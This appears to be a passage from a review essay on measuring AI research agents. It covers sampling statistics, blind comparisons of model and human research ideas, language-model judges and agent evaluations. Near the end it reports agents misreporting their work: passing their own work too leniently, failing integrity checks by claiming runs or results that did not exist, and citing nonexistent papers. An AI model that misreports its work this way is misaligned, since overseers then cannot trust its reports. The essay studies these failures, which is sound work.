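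Each of the three figures is valid for a different claim. A company with a program that checks proofs can run a model a hundred times and keep a proof that works, so pass@100 is the relevant figure for it. If a model succeeds in 1 percent of independent attempts, it has a 63 percent chance of succeeding at least once in a hundred. But comparing that 63 percent with the success rate of people who tried once would be unfair, unless the tester is comparing equal budgets rather than equal numbers of attempts.

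Where no such program exists, someone has to recognize the successful attempt. In *From Reproduction to Replication*, Kim, Wilf and colleagues (2025) removed functions from the code of published machine learning papers and asked agents to restore them and reproduce the results. With one function missing, an agent based on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, succeeded 35.3 percent of the time on one try and 48.2 percent within five. When the model had to pick its own best attempt, its success rate fell between those two figures. Later models may choose better, but pass@*k* assumes that the successful attempt will be recognized every time.

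### The best run and the average run

Reporting the best run is more misleading than reporting pass@*k*, because readers may take it for a typical run. Bjarnason and colleagues ran the same agent ten times on a benchmark of 500 tasks, and its score ranged from 21.4 to 26.4 percent, with an average of 23.9. A developer who published the highest score could claim a five-point improvement over the lowest without changing the agent. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that detecting a real improvement of two points requires about nine runs of the benchmark for each agent, and detecting an improvement of one point requires 36.

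The same thing happens when testers search for a good prompt. Suppose they try 20 prompts on 20 problems each, and every prompt has a true success rate of 5 percent. Any one prompt has a 7.5 percent chance of solving three or more problems. If the results are independent, there is a 79 percent chance that at least one of the 20 prompts does so. Testers who saw this would probably conclude that they had found a prompt with a success rate of at least 15 percent. Trying many prompts is a legitimate part of elicitation, but the testers then have to measure the winning prompt on new problems.

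Averages can also mislead when a few results are worth far more than the rest, as is common in research. Suppose 99 percent of a model's papers have a value of 1 and the other 1 percent have a value of 1,000, so the true average is about 11. A tester who samples 20 papers has an 82 percent chance of finding no valuable one and reporting an average of exactly 1. If the sample includes one valuable paper, the average is about 51. No sample of 20 gives an average close to 11. In the most likely case, all the sampled papers have the same value, so the calculated standard error is zero and the tester has no sign that the average is wrong.

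Miller's error bars rely on a theorem that requires a large number of questions, and 20 is far too few when outcomes are this uneven. It is safer to define success in advance and report how many trials succeeded. That count doesn't measure how valuable the best result was, so it makes sense to describe that result separately.

### Getting by with fewer trials

If a model and a group of researchers attempt the same problems, the tester can compare them problem by problem. This removes the part of the variation that comes from some problems being harder for everyone. According to Miller's formula, if two sets of scores vary equally and have a correlation of 0.5, pairing halves the number of problems needed. (His own worked example puts the saving at a third, which appears to be an arithmetical slip.)

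For outcomes that are either success or failure, Mustahsan and colleagues recommend McNemar's test, which uses only the problems that one side solves and the other doesn't. Suppose a model solves 15 of 100 problems and the researchers solve 7. If the results are treated as separate groups, chance would produce a difference at least this large about 7 percent of the time, which misses the usual 5 percent standard. But if five of the solved problems were the same for both sides, the model alone solved ten and the researchers alone solved two. The test statistic is then (|10 − 2| − 1)² / (10 + 2), or 4.08, which exceeds the threshold of 3.84. If the two sides had solved entirely different problems, the statistic would be only 2.2, so pairing helps when both find the same problems easy.

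Grading partial progress also reduces the number of trials needed, because a model that fails at the last step then scores higher than one that fails at the first. *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research* calculates that 63 people per group are enough to detect a difference in average scores of half a standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual scores spread. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) grades coding agents this way, giving each finished product a continuous score instead of a pass or a fail. The risk is that a model could earn a good average score by planning experiments well, without ever reaching a correct new result.

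Finally, a tester can stop early if they fix the stopping rule in advance. To test whether a model's success rate is at least 5 percent, for example, the tester can continue until the first success or the 59th failure. If the true rate is 5 percent, this takes 19 trials on average. However, dividing the one success by the number of trials would overstate the rate, most obviously if the first trial succeeds and the estimate is 100 percent.

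A more general method is the sequential probability ratio test, which Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s. Suppose the question is whether a model's success rate is 5 or 10 percent. A success is twice as likely under the higher rate, so each success multiplies a running score by 2. A failure is slightly less likely under the higher rate (90 percent instead of 95), so each failure multiplies the score by 0.947. The score starts at 1, and the tester decides for 10 percent if it reaches 16 and for 5 percent if it falls to 0.21. These limits keep the two error rates close to 5 and 20 percent. The test takes roughly 80 to 110 trials on average, compared with 150 for a fixed-length test with the same error rates.

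Stopping as soon as the result looks good raises the rate of false positives. When there is no real difference, a tester who applies the usual 5 percent standard after each of five equal batches, and stops at the first significant result, will report a difference about 14 percent of the time.

### A randomized trial with few successes

A large trial from 2025 ran into several of these difficulties. It tested whether language models help beginners in a laboratory, not whether models can do novel research, but its success rates were as low as one might expect in research. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to two groups. One group of 77 could use language models and the internet, and the other 76 people could use only the internet. Participants worked alone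 for up to 39 sessions over eight weeks. The researchers registered their main outcome, completion of a sequence of three tasks, before the trial began, and the graders didn't know which group each participant was in.

Four people in the model group completed the sequence (5.2 percent), compared with five in the internet group (6.6 percent). Hong and colleagues used Fisher's exact test, which is suitable for small counts. Given nine successes in total, chance alone would place at least four of them in the model group 75.9 percent of the time (*P* = 0.759), so the result gives no reason to think that the models helped. This *P* value is not the probability that the models made no difference.

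The confidence interval is more informative. It runs from 9.9 percentage points in favor of the internet group to 6.9 points in favor of the model group. When the researchers planned the trial, they expected the model to raise the completion rate from 18.8 to 40.4 percent. The data clearly exclude a benefit of that size, 21.6 points, but they do not exclude a doubling of the internet group's rate, which would be a benefit of only 6.6 points. The model group's true completion rate could be anywhere from about a quarter of the internet group's to 2.6 times as high.

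With about 75 people per group, the trial would have had 90 percent power at the rates its planners expected. The low completion rate in the internet group reduced that power. Hong and colleagues calculate that they had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success (a rise in the rate from 6.6 to about 12 percent) and a 73 percent chance of detecting a tripling. By the formula for two groups, reliably detecting an increase from 6.6 to 13.2 percent would take about 320 people per group, or roughly 250 with the trial's one-sided test, which can detect only a benefit.

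The researchers also compared the groups on five individual tasks. Among people who attended nearly all sessions, the model group did significantly better on one task (*P* = 0.025), but the researchers did not correct for the number of comparisons. Five independent tests at the 5 percent level produce at least one false positive 23 percent of the time.

The trial's graded analysis suggests more of a benefit. It divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and for 21 of those steps, the share of people who reached them was higher in the group with language models. In a statistical model, the probability that access to language models helped people get further was between 81 and 96 percent, depending on the task. So language models may have helped beginners get started and make progress, even though the trial found no increase in the number who finished.

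## Blind comparisons of ideas from models and researchers

A research project can take months, but an expert can read and score a research proposal in about half an hour. Two linked experiments at Stanford University used expert scores to compare a language model with human researchers. In the first, reviewers scored proposals without knowing whether a person or a model had written them. In the second, other researchers carried out some of the proposals, and reviewers scored the finished projects. Both experiments used a model from 2024, so their scores are out of date, but nobody appears to have repeated the second experiment with newer models.

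### The ideation study

For *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024), Si, Yang and Hashimoto recruited 49 researchers in natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with text, to write one proposal each. The researchers, mostly doctoral students, had published 12 papers on average. The proposals had to be about prompting, which means changing a language model's instructions to get better results, because such projects are cheap to carry out. Each writer chose one of seven topics: bias, coding, safety, multilingual tasks, factual accuracy, mathematics, or the uncertainty of a model's answers. Writers had ten days and received $300 each, with a $1,000 bonus for the five best proposals.

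The competing proposals came from an agent built on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For each topic, the agent searched for relevant papers and wrote 4,000 short ideas. A program discarded about 95 percent because they were too similar to others, leaving roughly 200. The agent then ranked its proposals in a tournament, repeatedly judging which of two was better.

The reviewers saw 49 proposals from each of three conditions: proposals by human experts, proposals that the agent had ranked highest among its own, and proposals that Si had picked by hand from the agent's output. All three conditions had the same mix of topics. To hide the source, Si and colleagues gave people and the agent the same template and had a language model rewrite every proposal in a uniform style. Si checked that the human proposals had kept their content. In a small test, experts who tried to distinguish the rewritten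 human proposals from the agent's were right half the time.

79 reviewers wrote 298 reviews, scoring each proposal from 1 to 10. The average novelty score was 4.86 for human proposals, 5.62 for model proposals selected by the agent and 5.78 for those selected by Si. Both differences from the human score were statistically significant, whether the researchers counted each review, each proposal or each reviewer as one data point. Model proposals scored slightly lower on feasibility, but this could easily be chance. The average overall scores, in the same order, were 4.69, 4.83 and 5.32, and they did not differ significantly when each proposal counted as one data point.

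The writers and the agent selected their ideas differently. Of the 49 writers, 37 thought of their idea on the spot, and on average the writers ranked their idea in the top 43 percent of those they had worked on. The agent's 49 entries were the top 3 or 4 percent of about 1,400 distinct ideas. The study therefore compared fairly ordinary human ideas with the best of a large batch of model ideas. This is reasonable for testing what each side can deliver on request, but it doesn't show that a typical model idea is more novel than a typical human one.

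The reviewers also often disagreed. Si and colleagues split each proposal's reviewers into two groups and used one group's scores to pick out the top and bottom quarters of proposals. The other group agreed with this sorting 56.1 percent of the time, when guessing would give 50 percent. By the same measure, reviewers of papers on language models submitted to a leading machine learning conference agreed 71.9 percent of the time. Random disagreement makes real differences harder to detect. It can't explain why model proposals scored higher, but a bias that reviewers share could. Reviewers' overall scores correlated strongly with how exciting they found a proposal (0.85) and very weakly with how feasible they thought it was (0.10).

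### Copying that the reviewers missed

Reviewers can compare a proposal only with papers they know or happen to look up. In *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, Gupta and Pruthi (2025) instead asked 13 experts to presume that a model's work was copied and search for the source. The experts examined 50 documents: 36 proposals that Gupta and Pruthi generated with the Stanford agent's code, four model proposals that Si and colleagues published as examples, and ten papers by the AI Scientist, an automated research system.

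In 12 of the 50 cases (24 percent), the method matched earlier work step by step or borrowed a large part of it without credit, and that work's authors confirmed this. Including the cases in which Gupta and Pruthi could not reach the authors raises the share to 36 percent.

Two of the four examples from the ideation study were among the confirmed cases. One of them, "Semantic Resonance Uncertainty Quantification", closely followed a 2023 paper but renamed its parts, calling a "weighted adjacency matrix" a "resonance graph". The ideation study's reviewers had given this proposal an average overall score of 6, while the average for human proposals was 4.7.

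Experts who expect copying may overestimate it. In four cases, the supposed source's authors lowered the experts' similarity score by two or more points on a five-point scale, and the confirmed figure accounts for this. A bigger problem is that the experts examined no human proposals. Reviewers in the ideation study criticized several human proposals as small changes to known methods, so some might have failed the same test.

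Automated checks missed many copied proposals. Gupta and Pruthi had a model disguise the content of 480 real papers as new proposals, and then tried to detect the copying. One method, similar to the Stanford agent's own check, searches a database of papers and has a language model compare the results with the proposal. It caught 51 percent of the copied proposals with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 69 percent with GPT-4o. When given the source paper, both models recognized the copying about 89 percent of the time, so the main difficulty is finding the source. The commercial plagiarism detector Turnitin caught none of the 36 proposals the researchers submitted.

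### The execution study

In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) tested whether the proposals led to good research. They asked researchers which of the seven topics they preferred, then assigned each researcher a random proposal on a preferred topic without revealing its source. The researchers could change details such as the dataset but not the proposed method. Of the 66 people who started, 43 finished, 19 of them with human ideas and 24 with model ideas. Only one of the others stopped because of the idea, which was too vague to carry out. Those who finished spent an average of 103 hours on the project and wrote a short paper. Then 58 reviewers, who also didn't know the source of the ideas, wrote 181 reviews, four or five for each project.

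The table gives the average scores of the 43 ideas before and after execution, on a scale of 1 to 10.

| Score | Human ideas: before | After | Change | Model ideas: before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | −0.01 | 5.78 | 4.73 | −1.05 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | +0.08 | 5.65 | 3.90 | −1.76 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | −0.05 | 6.00 | 4.13 | −1.88 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | −0.63 | 5.38 | 3.41 | −1.98 |

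Human ideas scored higher on average on every measure after execution, but the statistical significance of the differences depends on the unit of analysis. When Si and colleagues treated each of the 181 reviews as a data point, human ideas scored significantly higher on excitement, effectiveness, soundness and the overall score (*P* = 0.01 for each). When they counted each of the 43 projects once, no difference was significant (*P* = 0.175 for the overall score).

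The project is the right unit of analysis because the researchers assigned ideas to projects, not reviews. Reviews of the same project are correlated, like repeated runs on the same problem, so treating them as independent overstates the evidence. The test on reviews was also one-sided, while the test on projects counted differences in either direction, which roughly doubles the *P* value. A one-sided test on projects would have given about 0.09, still above the usual threshold of 0.05.

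A third analysis compared each idea's score after execution with its score before. Model ideas lost significantly more than human ideas on all four measures (*P* = 0.004 for the overall score). Model ideas were 0.79 points ahead overall before execution and 0.56 behind afterwards, and the comparison of changes adds these two gaps together, which gave this analysis a larger effect to detect. That is a better explanation for the clear result than the one Si and colleagues give, which is that subtracting the earlier score removes differences in quality between ideas. They found that scores before and after execution were mostly only weakly correlated, so the subtraction can't have removed much.

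The result is therefore good evidence that reviewers had overrated the model's ideas relative to the human ones, but weaker evidence that the human ideas were better. Chance may also have enlarged the drop. Before execution, the 24 model ideas scored 6.0 for expected effectiveness, compared with about 5.5 for all model proposals in the ideation study, and scores that are high partly by luck tend to fall when the ideas are scored again.

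The reviewers' comments help explain the drop. Before execution, many reviewers scored a proposal on the assumption that the method would work. After execution, reviewers could see, for example, that a model idea called "Empathetic Cascading Networks" did little better than simply asking for an empathetic answer. They also noticed missing comparisons with existing methods and heavy computing requirements, which reviewers of the proposals had rarely mentioned.

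Some of the model's proposals called for elaborate studies with native speakers or other experts. The researchers replaced these studies with automatic scoring in six projects to save time and money, and at least one reviewer then criticized the lack of human evaluation. Leaving out those six projects did not change the conclusions.

The two studies can compare the quality of ideas in one narrow field, but they can't show whether a model could carry a project through, because people did all the work after the proposal stage. In 2024, Si and colleagues built an agent to execute ideas. Its code ran, but the agent often skipped or changed steps of the proposed method, which made its results misleading.

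### Newer models

A blind review in *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, November 2026) found a similar weakness in more recent models. Six models released between April 2025 and September 2026 wrote proposals in four areas of computer science, using only literature published through 2025. Eleven reviewers scored 96 model proposals and 96 papers that researchers had published in 2026. On a scale of 0 to 100, the overall rating was 38.5 for the proposals and 49.5 for the papers. The gap was smallest for presentation (58 against 63) and largest for expected success (50 against 71). Proposals from the best-rated model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, scored higher than the papers on soundness, presentation and contribution but lower on expected success.

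This comparison was less even than the one at Stanford. Reviewers guessed that 86 percent of the model proposals were AI-generated, compared with 39 percent of the papers, so their opinion of AI may have affected the scores. Researchers had also already carried out the human ideas and considered the results worth publishing, while the model ideas had not been through this selection. Some of the models were small and inexpensive, such as Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, and stronger models may do better.

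Testers can avoid subjective reviews and the work of executing ideas by asking for predictions that they can check immediately. In *Artificial intelligences and human scientists exhibit complementary strengths in theory building*, Li, Zoumpoulis and colleagues (2026) asked 13 senior researchers, 60 doctoral students and 25 language models to predict which features of an academic paper, such as the share of women among its authors, are associated with a discussion of racial or gender inequality in its title and abstract. The participants also had to write a causal theory to explain their predictions. Li and colleagues compared the predictions with a statistical analysis of a large collection of papers, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, 0 is chance and −1 is complete disagreement.

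| Prediction task | Average researcher | Average model |
|---|---|---|
| Racial inequality, single features | 0.41 | 0.42 |
| Gender inequality, single features | 0.58 | 0.62 |
| Racial inequality, pairs of features | 0.13 | 0.40 |
| Gender inequality, pairs of features | near chance | near chance |

The models did significantly better than people on two of the four tasks. Combining predictions improved human results more than model results, because people's errors differed and partly canceled out. On single features for racial inequality, the combined human prediction scored 0.58 and the combined model prediction scored 0.48.

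Two senior academics rated a sample of the theories without knowing their source and preferred those written by models. The models' theories were longer and had more causal steps and more unobserved variables. A language model also rated all the theories, and its scores closely matched the academics'. It gave higher scores to theories with more causal steps. But these theories did not predict the data any better so, as in the execution study, readers' ratings were a poor guide to how well ideas would do when tested.

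After seeing the data, the models revised their theories more than people did. People made larger changes when their predictions had been further off, while the models' revisions had no clear relation to the size of their errors.

The predictions concerned correlations in published papers, and a theory can be valuable even if it predicts these badly. Still, the design is much cheaper than an execution study, and it works in any field where a tester can keep the data hidden until the theories have been submitted.

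### The range of ideas

The quality of individual ideas matters less if a model keeps proposing the same ones. The Stanford agent produced duplicate ideas, and later studies have found that ideas from many different models and scaffolds also tend to be similar.

Tang and Yang (2026), in *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration*, generated 219,655 ideas in 12 scientific fields with five language models and five scaffolds. They measured how far apart the ideas were by converting each one into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The average distance between two model ideas in the same research area was 7.5 percent smaller than between two human papers. Model ideas were more concentrated in every field except mathematics. In all fields, they were also closer to the agents' starting papers than later human papers citing those papers were. Four of the five models were fairly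 small, but the ideas from the largest, GPT-5.4, covered an even narrower range than those from the others.

In *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas*, Chen, Zhao and Cohan (2026) compared the ideas in 11,683 published papers in machine learning and the natural sciences with ideas from nine models. They identified four to eight earlier works that had probably inspired each paper, then asked the models for a new idea based on the same works. Depending on the model, 47 to 64 percent of its ideas started from the claim that separate lines of work needed connecting, compared with 12 percent of the human ideas. Combining existing approaches was the main method in 23 to 39 percent of model ideas and 5 percent of human ones.

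The instructions probably account for part of this difference. The models received a handful of papers and an instruction to look for gaps across them, which encourages ideas that combine the papers. The human authors chose their own reading and had no such instruction.

Models also seem better at finding problems than ways to solve them. *Can Frontier Auto Researchers Reconstruct Human Research Decisions in AI?* (2026) used a checklist to compare ideas from automated research systems with a human paper on the same literature. The ideas fully matched 24 percent of the checklist items about the research problem, but only 5 percent of those about the research gap, the motivation or the method.

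A proposal may match no human paper because it is original, so Zhong and colleagues compared the blind review scores of matched and unmatched proposals. Proposals with no counterpart among the 2026 papers scored 47 out of 100 on expected success, and those with one scored 54. In the reviewers' opinion, most of the unmatched proposals were not good ideas that researchers had overlooked.

### Language models as judges of novelty

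Expert reviews are slow and expensive, so developers of research agents often have a language model score the ideas instead. In the ideation study, the best model judge matched the human reviewers' sorting of proposals into good and bad 53.3 percent of the time, slightly less often than the reviewers agreed with one another. Newer model judges still have serious faults.

Language models tend to be too generous when they judge research ideas. Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*, asked scientists to rate hypotheses that models had generated from open questions in the scientists' own recent papers, and obtained 25,139 sets of ratings. The scores of three model judges correlated with the experts' scores at 0.35 at most, mainly because the judges rated almost everything as fairly good, while the experts rated weak ideas harshly. *Is this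 Idea Novel?* (2026) reports that models rarely called an idea "not novel" on a benchmark of 1,381 ideas written by experts. *Think-Probe-Respond* (2026) found that six recent models mostly gave scores near the middle of the scale on the same benchmark.

Model judges may also favor ideas that come from models. In the experiment by Bao and colleagues, two model judges rated model hypotheses as more novel than the scientists' own. Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, gave them 6.67 on a nine-point scale and the scientists' 4.36. *On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment* (Sinhahajari, Majumder and Poria, 2026) compared model judges with people. For 50 papers, it paired each paper's own research question with the best of five questions by GPT-5.5. Two experts, who did not know the source, judged which question was less obvious. One chose the paper's question in 78 percent of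 pairs and the other in 56 percent, while two model judges chose GPT-5.5's in 82 and 52 percent. The experts thought many of the model's questions were narrow and too closely tied to the papers it had read. However, the experts agreed on only 60 percent of the pairs, so their judgments are also an uncertain standard.

A judge's verdict can also depend on small details of the prompt. In *Old Ideas, Novel Problems*, Sternlicht, Shahid and colleagues (2026) had six models judge pairs of ideas. One idea in each pair came from a highly rated conference paper whose originality reviewers had praised. The other came either from a language model or from a poorly rated paper that reviewers had called unoriginal. Telling a judge that reviewers had found one idea novel and the other not could reverse its verdict on more than half of the pairs and change its accuracy by more than 50 percentage points.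 The same wording made one judge more accurate and another less so. Searching for related papers or reasoning for longer made little difference. Some combinations of judge and prompt were fairly accurate, but a tester would need expert verdicts to identify them.

Sternlicht and colleagues also asked a computer science professor to compare 30 pairs of human and model ideas, most of them pairs that the strongest judge had got wrong. The professor, who didn't know which was which, found the human idea more novel every time. The ideation study had the opposite result, but here the human ideas came from the top tenth of accepted papers, and the model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, wrote each idea in a single attempt without access to the literature.

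Training a judge on expert opinions works better than prompting one. Bao and colleagues trained a fairly small model, Qwen3-14B, on their scientists' preferences, and it predicted those preferences up to 27 percent better than the leading alternatives. It also agreed with the scientists more than human reviewers agreed with each other. But the scientists were more willing to pursue hypotheses they thought likely to be true than ones they thought novel, so a judge trained on their preferences may undervalue surprising ideas.

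## Agents given open research questions

An agent given an open research question returns a paper that can't be graded against an answer key. Some testers submit the papers to a conference, where reviewers don't know who wrote them. Others have the papers judged by researchers who have spent months on the same question, or check each paper against conditions that scientists wrote in advance. Developers of research agents often use another language model as the reviewer. The verdicts range from outright rejection to a rating above that of the average conference paper, and differences between models explain only part of that range.

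### Blind peer review

The AI Scientist, a system developed mainly at the company Sakana AI, proposes ideas in machine learning, runs the experiments and writes the paper. Yamada, Lange and colleagues submitted three of the system's papers to a workshop at the 2025 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), as they describe in *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (2026). The models behind these papers therefore date from early 2025 or before. The organizers agreed to the experiment and told reviewers that some of the 43 submissions came from an AI system, but not which ones.

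One paper, which reported a negative result, received scores of 6, 7 and 6. Its average of 6.33 was above the workshop's usual threshold, and the organizers said they would most likely have accepted it. Yamada and colleagues withdrew it, as they had planned for any accepted paper. The other two papers scored below the threshold.

The workshop accepted 70 percent of submissions, compared with 32 percent at the main conference. If three typical human submissions each had a 70 percent chance of acceptance, there would be a 22 percent chance that at most one was accepted. One success in three is therefore compatible with the agent being as good as the workshop's human authors, or much worse. Yamada and colleagues reviewed the papers themselves and concluded that one was good enough for a workshop and none for the main conference.

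The researchers also picked the most promising outputs by hand at each stage, checking that the idea suited the workshop, that the code ran and did what the idea required, and that the formatting was correct. They argue that without this filtering the system would still have produced the same three papers, but along with others and at a higher total cost. That is a good defense of the claim that the system can produce such papers, but three hand-picked papers can't show how often it does.

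In 2025, the main conference of the Association for Computational Linguistics accepted a paper by Zochi, a system from the company Intology, on getting language models to break their safety rules. According to *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), people helped prepare the manuscript, review it internally and answer the conference's reviewers. The acceptance shows that work done largely by an agent can satisfy reviewers at a major conference, but it is a single case.

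Kirgis and colleagues point out that generating a paper is cheap, so a developer can submit many, announce the acceptances and never mention the rejections.

### How much luck a verdict contains

In 2014 and 2021, the organizers of NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, had two separate committees review the same papers to measure how much acceptance depends on luck. *FARS* (Tang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports that in 2021 the committees' average scores had a correlation of only about 0.58, and that the committees reached different decisions on 23 percent of the papers.

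Both committees reject most papers, so a disagreement of 23 percent affects a large share of the papers they accept. If each committee accepts 23 papers out of 100 and they disagree on 23, then each rejects 11 or 12 of the papers the other accepts. This matches the finding, which Kirgis and colleagues cite, that about half of accepted papers would be rejected if the conference repeated the process. Committees that drew lots would have disagreed on about 35 papers, so reviewing is better than a lottery, but not by a wide margin. A paper that just clears the bar, like the one from the AI Scientist, could easily have failed with other reviewers.

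Tang and colleagues dealt with the problem of hidden rejections by publishing everything their system produced. FARS (Fully Automated Research System) ran for 417 hours and wrote 166 short papers on AI, for about $1,120 each. In March and April 2026, 55 volunteers wrote 282 reviews covering 140 of the papers. The reviewers knew that an AI system had written the papers and could inspect the code and logs. Two of the named reviewers had helped build the system.

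Reviewers could give 0, 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10, with 6 as the threshold for acceptance. The average paper scored 3.23, and 16 papers (11 percent) averaged at least 6. Fourteen of those 16 had only one reviewer. Of the 95 papers with two or three reviewers, only two averaged at least 6.

Even those two papers may have got their scores by luck. No reviewer gave any paper more than a 6, so a paper could average 6 only if all of its reviewers gave it a 6. The 95 papers received 237 reviews, 36 of which gave a 6. If those 36 scores had been assigned at random, we would expect about one paper to receive only sixes. A tester who relied on single reviews would have concluded that 31 percent of papers were acceptable (14 of the 45 with one reviewer), compared with only 2 percent of papers with more than one reviewer.

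Access to the files also helped reviewers find integrity problems, such as citations to papers that don't exist or results that the logs did not support. At least one reviewer recorded an integrity problem in 39 of the 140 papers. Conference reviewers rarely have the time or the files to find such problems.

### Shadow evaluations

Kirgis and colleagues developed the shadow evaluation, in which an agent works on the central question of a paper that is not yet public. The paper's authors, rather than anonymous reviewers, grade the result as they would a conference submission. The agent cannot look up the answer, and the graders have already spent months on the question.

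They used two papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026. Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute had asked whether a language model's personality can be divided into separate traits that people can control by changing the model's weights, the numbers it learns in training. Researchers at the University of Toronto had set out to build a detector for models that make predictions from tables of data. It had to raise an alarm when new data made the model less accurate, but not when the data had changed harmlessly.

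Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each question for up to six days in OpenClaw, an open scaffold. It had $3,000 of model credits, a virtual computer, graphics processors for experiments and full access to the web. It could also send drafts to AI reviewers. The testers repaired a software fault and asked for more readable drafts. They also extended the deadline from five days to six because both agents had finished with papers that their own AI reviewer rated a weak reject.

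The authors gave the personality paper 2 out of 6 (reject) and the detector paper 1 out of 6 (strong reject). They found the experiments poorly motivated and the writing hard to follow. The detector agent tried a few signals from inside the model without success, then claimed that no such signal could work. The Toronto reviewer called this "a huge leap".

The agents did the engineering well. They ran hundreds of experiments, fixed failing machines and compiled complete papers. Both graders were impressed by the literature reviews, and both thought the agents' first hypotheses resembled the graders' own early ideas. The personality agent also found that training a model only on the style of misaligned answers did not make it misbehave more broadly, a minor discovery that interested the graders.

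Kirgis and colleagues used the logs to identify five reasons for the failures. The agents had poor judgment about what counts as publishable evidence, and they rejected promising hypotheses after tests on small, handpicked or artificial datasets. They were uncreative in dealing with criticism. Their own AI reviewer never recommended acceptance, and they added caveats and narrowed their claims rather than redesigning the study. They rarely abandoned a failing approach to start again. The detector agent rejected six approaches within 14 hours and never returned to the search, although it had days left.

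The agents also managed their resources badly. Both left more than half of their model credits unspent, and the personality agent settled on a method after five hours, though it had planned 42 hours of exploration. Finally, they lost track of instructions as the project went on. Both papers exceeded the nine-page limit, so NeurIPS would have rejected them without review.

Twelve collaborators made predictions before the experiment, and their median estimate of the chance that a paper would earn at least a weak accept was 30 percent. If each paper had independently had that chance, both papers would have been rejected 49 percent of the time, so the two rejections are hardly evidence against the forecast. Ten of the twelve correctly expected the agents to take shortcuts that a skilled researcher would avoid. The group was too pessimistic about engineering and honesty. Nine of the eleven who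 answered expected the agents to get stuck in a loop of errors, and seven of eleven expected them to select favorable results. The agents instead started with ambitious claims and dropped them when the data did not support them.

A weak scaffold might have held the agents back, so Kirgis and colleagues repeated the detector project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, the company's own scaffold. This agent improved on the earlier work by finding a dataset with real rather than artificial shifts, but it again made no original contribution. It spent its $3,000 in little more than two days, mostly on trying out hypotheses, which left only a few hundred dollars for writing.

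Kirgis and colleagues list several limits of their study. It includes only five runs, two of them pilots, so the confidence bounds on any success rate are very wide. The graders knew that an AI system had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. The agents had to produce a paper and could not report that they had failed. Results might have differed on other questions, especially ones that require less creativity. The team disagreed about whether the agents lacked creativity or became fixed on an early idea. Some of the team's leaders are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without limit. The team could not test Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's strongest model at the time, because the company had restricted its abilities in AI research.

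These tests also had no human comparison, because nobody gave another group of researchers six days on the same problem. The researchers who wrote the papers had spent months on their questions and used far more computing power, but they objected mainly to poor reasoning and badly chosen data, which an extra month would not necessarily have fixed.

### Conditions that scientists write in advance

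Shadow evaluations take days of an expert's time for every paper. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Into the Unknown*, asked for the experts' judgment before the agents started, so that an automated judge could apply it to many papers. Ten scientists, nearly all from US national laboratories, proposed 15 follow-ups to their own papers in fields such as quantum computing, plasma physics and materials science. As far as they knew, nobody had published these follow-ups. The scientists also stated what a successful paper would have to show, and a language model turned their answers into detailed checklists, which the scientists corrected.

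Each agent received the original paper with its code and data, the direction for the follow-up, and all the conditions that the judge would apply. Agents had no time limit, and the testers restarted an agent up to five times if it stopped with unfinished work. Every submission then had to pass three gates:

- **Integrity:** the paper's claims match the code and logs, and the agent has not invented anything or claimed work that it did not do.
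- **Completeness:** the submission includes all the required files and records.
- **Sufficiency:** the results meet the scientist's conditions for success.

Nine agents each attempted all 15 problems, and none of the 135 submissions passed all three gates. Only one was complete, none was sufficient, and 114 failed the integrity gate. The table shows the results for each model, where "other conditions" are those for completeness and sufficiency.

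| Model | Integrity conditions met | Other conditions met | Papers passing integrity, of 15 | Papers meeting at least 90% of the sufficiency conditions, of 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 98% | 84% | 11 | 4 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 90% | 80% | 4 | 3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 89% | 75% | 6 | 3 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 67% | 71% | 0 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 60% | 67% | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 65% | 60% | 0 | 0 |
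| Kimi K3 | 57% | 53% | 0 | 0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 65% | 52% | 0 | 0 |
| GLM-5.3 | 54% | 44% | 0 | 0 |

No submission met every condition, but the share of conditions met shows clear progress. Claude Opus 4.8, the model in the main shadow evaluations, met 60 percent of the conditions for completeness and sufficiency, while Claude Opus 5.5 met 80 percent and GPT-6 Astra 84 percent. Meeting every condition is much harder than meeting most of them. A paper with an 84 percent chance of meeting each of 20 independent conditions would meet all of them only 3 percent of the time. Some conditions concern record-keeping, and 128 submissions lacked a required file or record, such as a timestamped plan or the log of each training run. The judge faulted fewer submissions (83) for missing the scientific targets.

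The agents worked much like those in the shadow evaluations. Lee and colleagues read the logs of 64 submissions and found that in 58 the agent had checked its own work too leniently. Claude Fable 5, for example, planned a set of experiments at two settings but wrote a program that ran them at only one. It then checked for completeness against that program's list, so it counted 41 of 41 runs as finished although four planned runs had never started. In 34 of the submissions, the agent noticed it had missed a requirement and reported the shortfall instead of trying to fix it.

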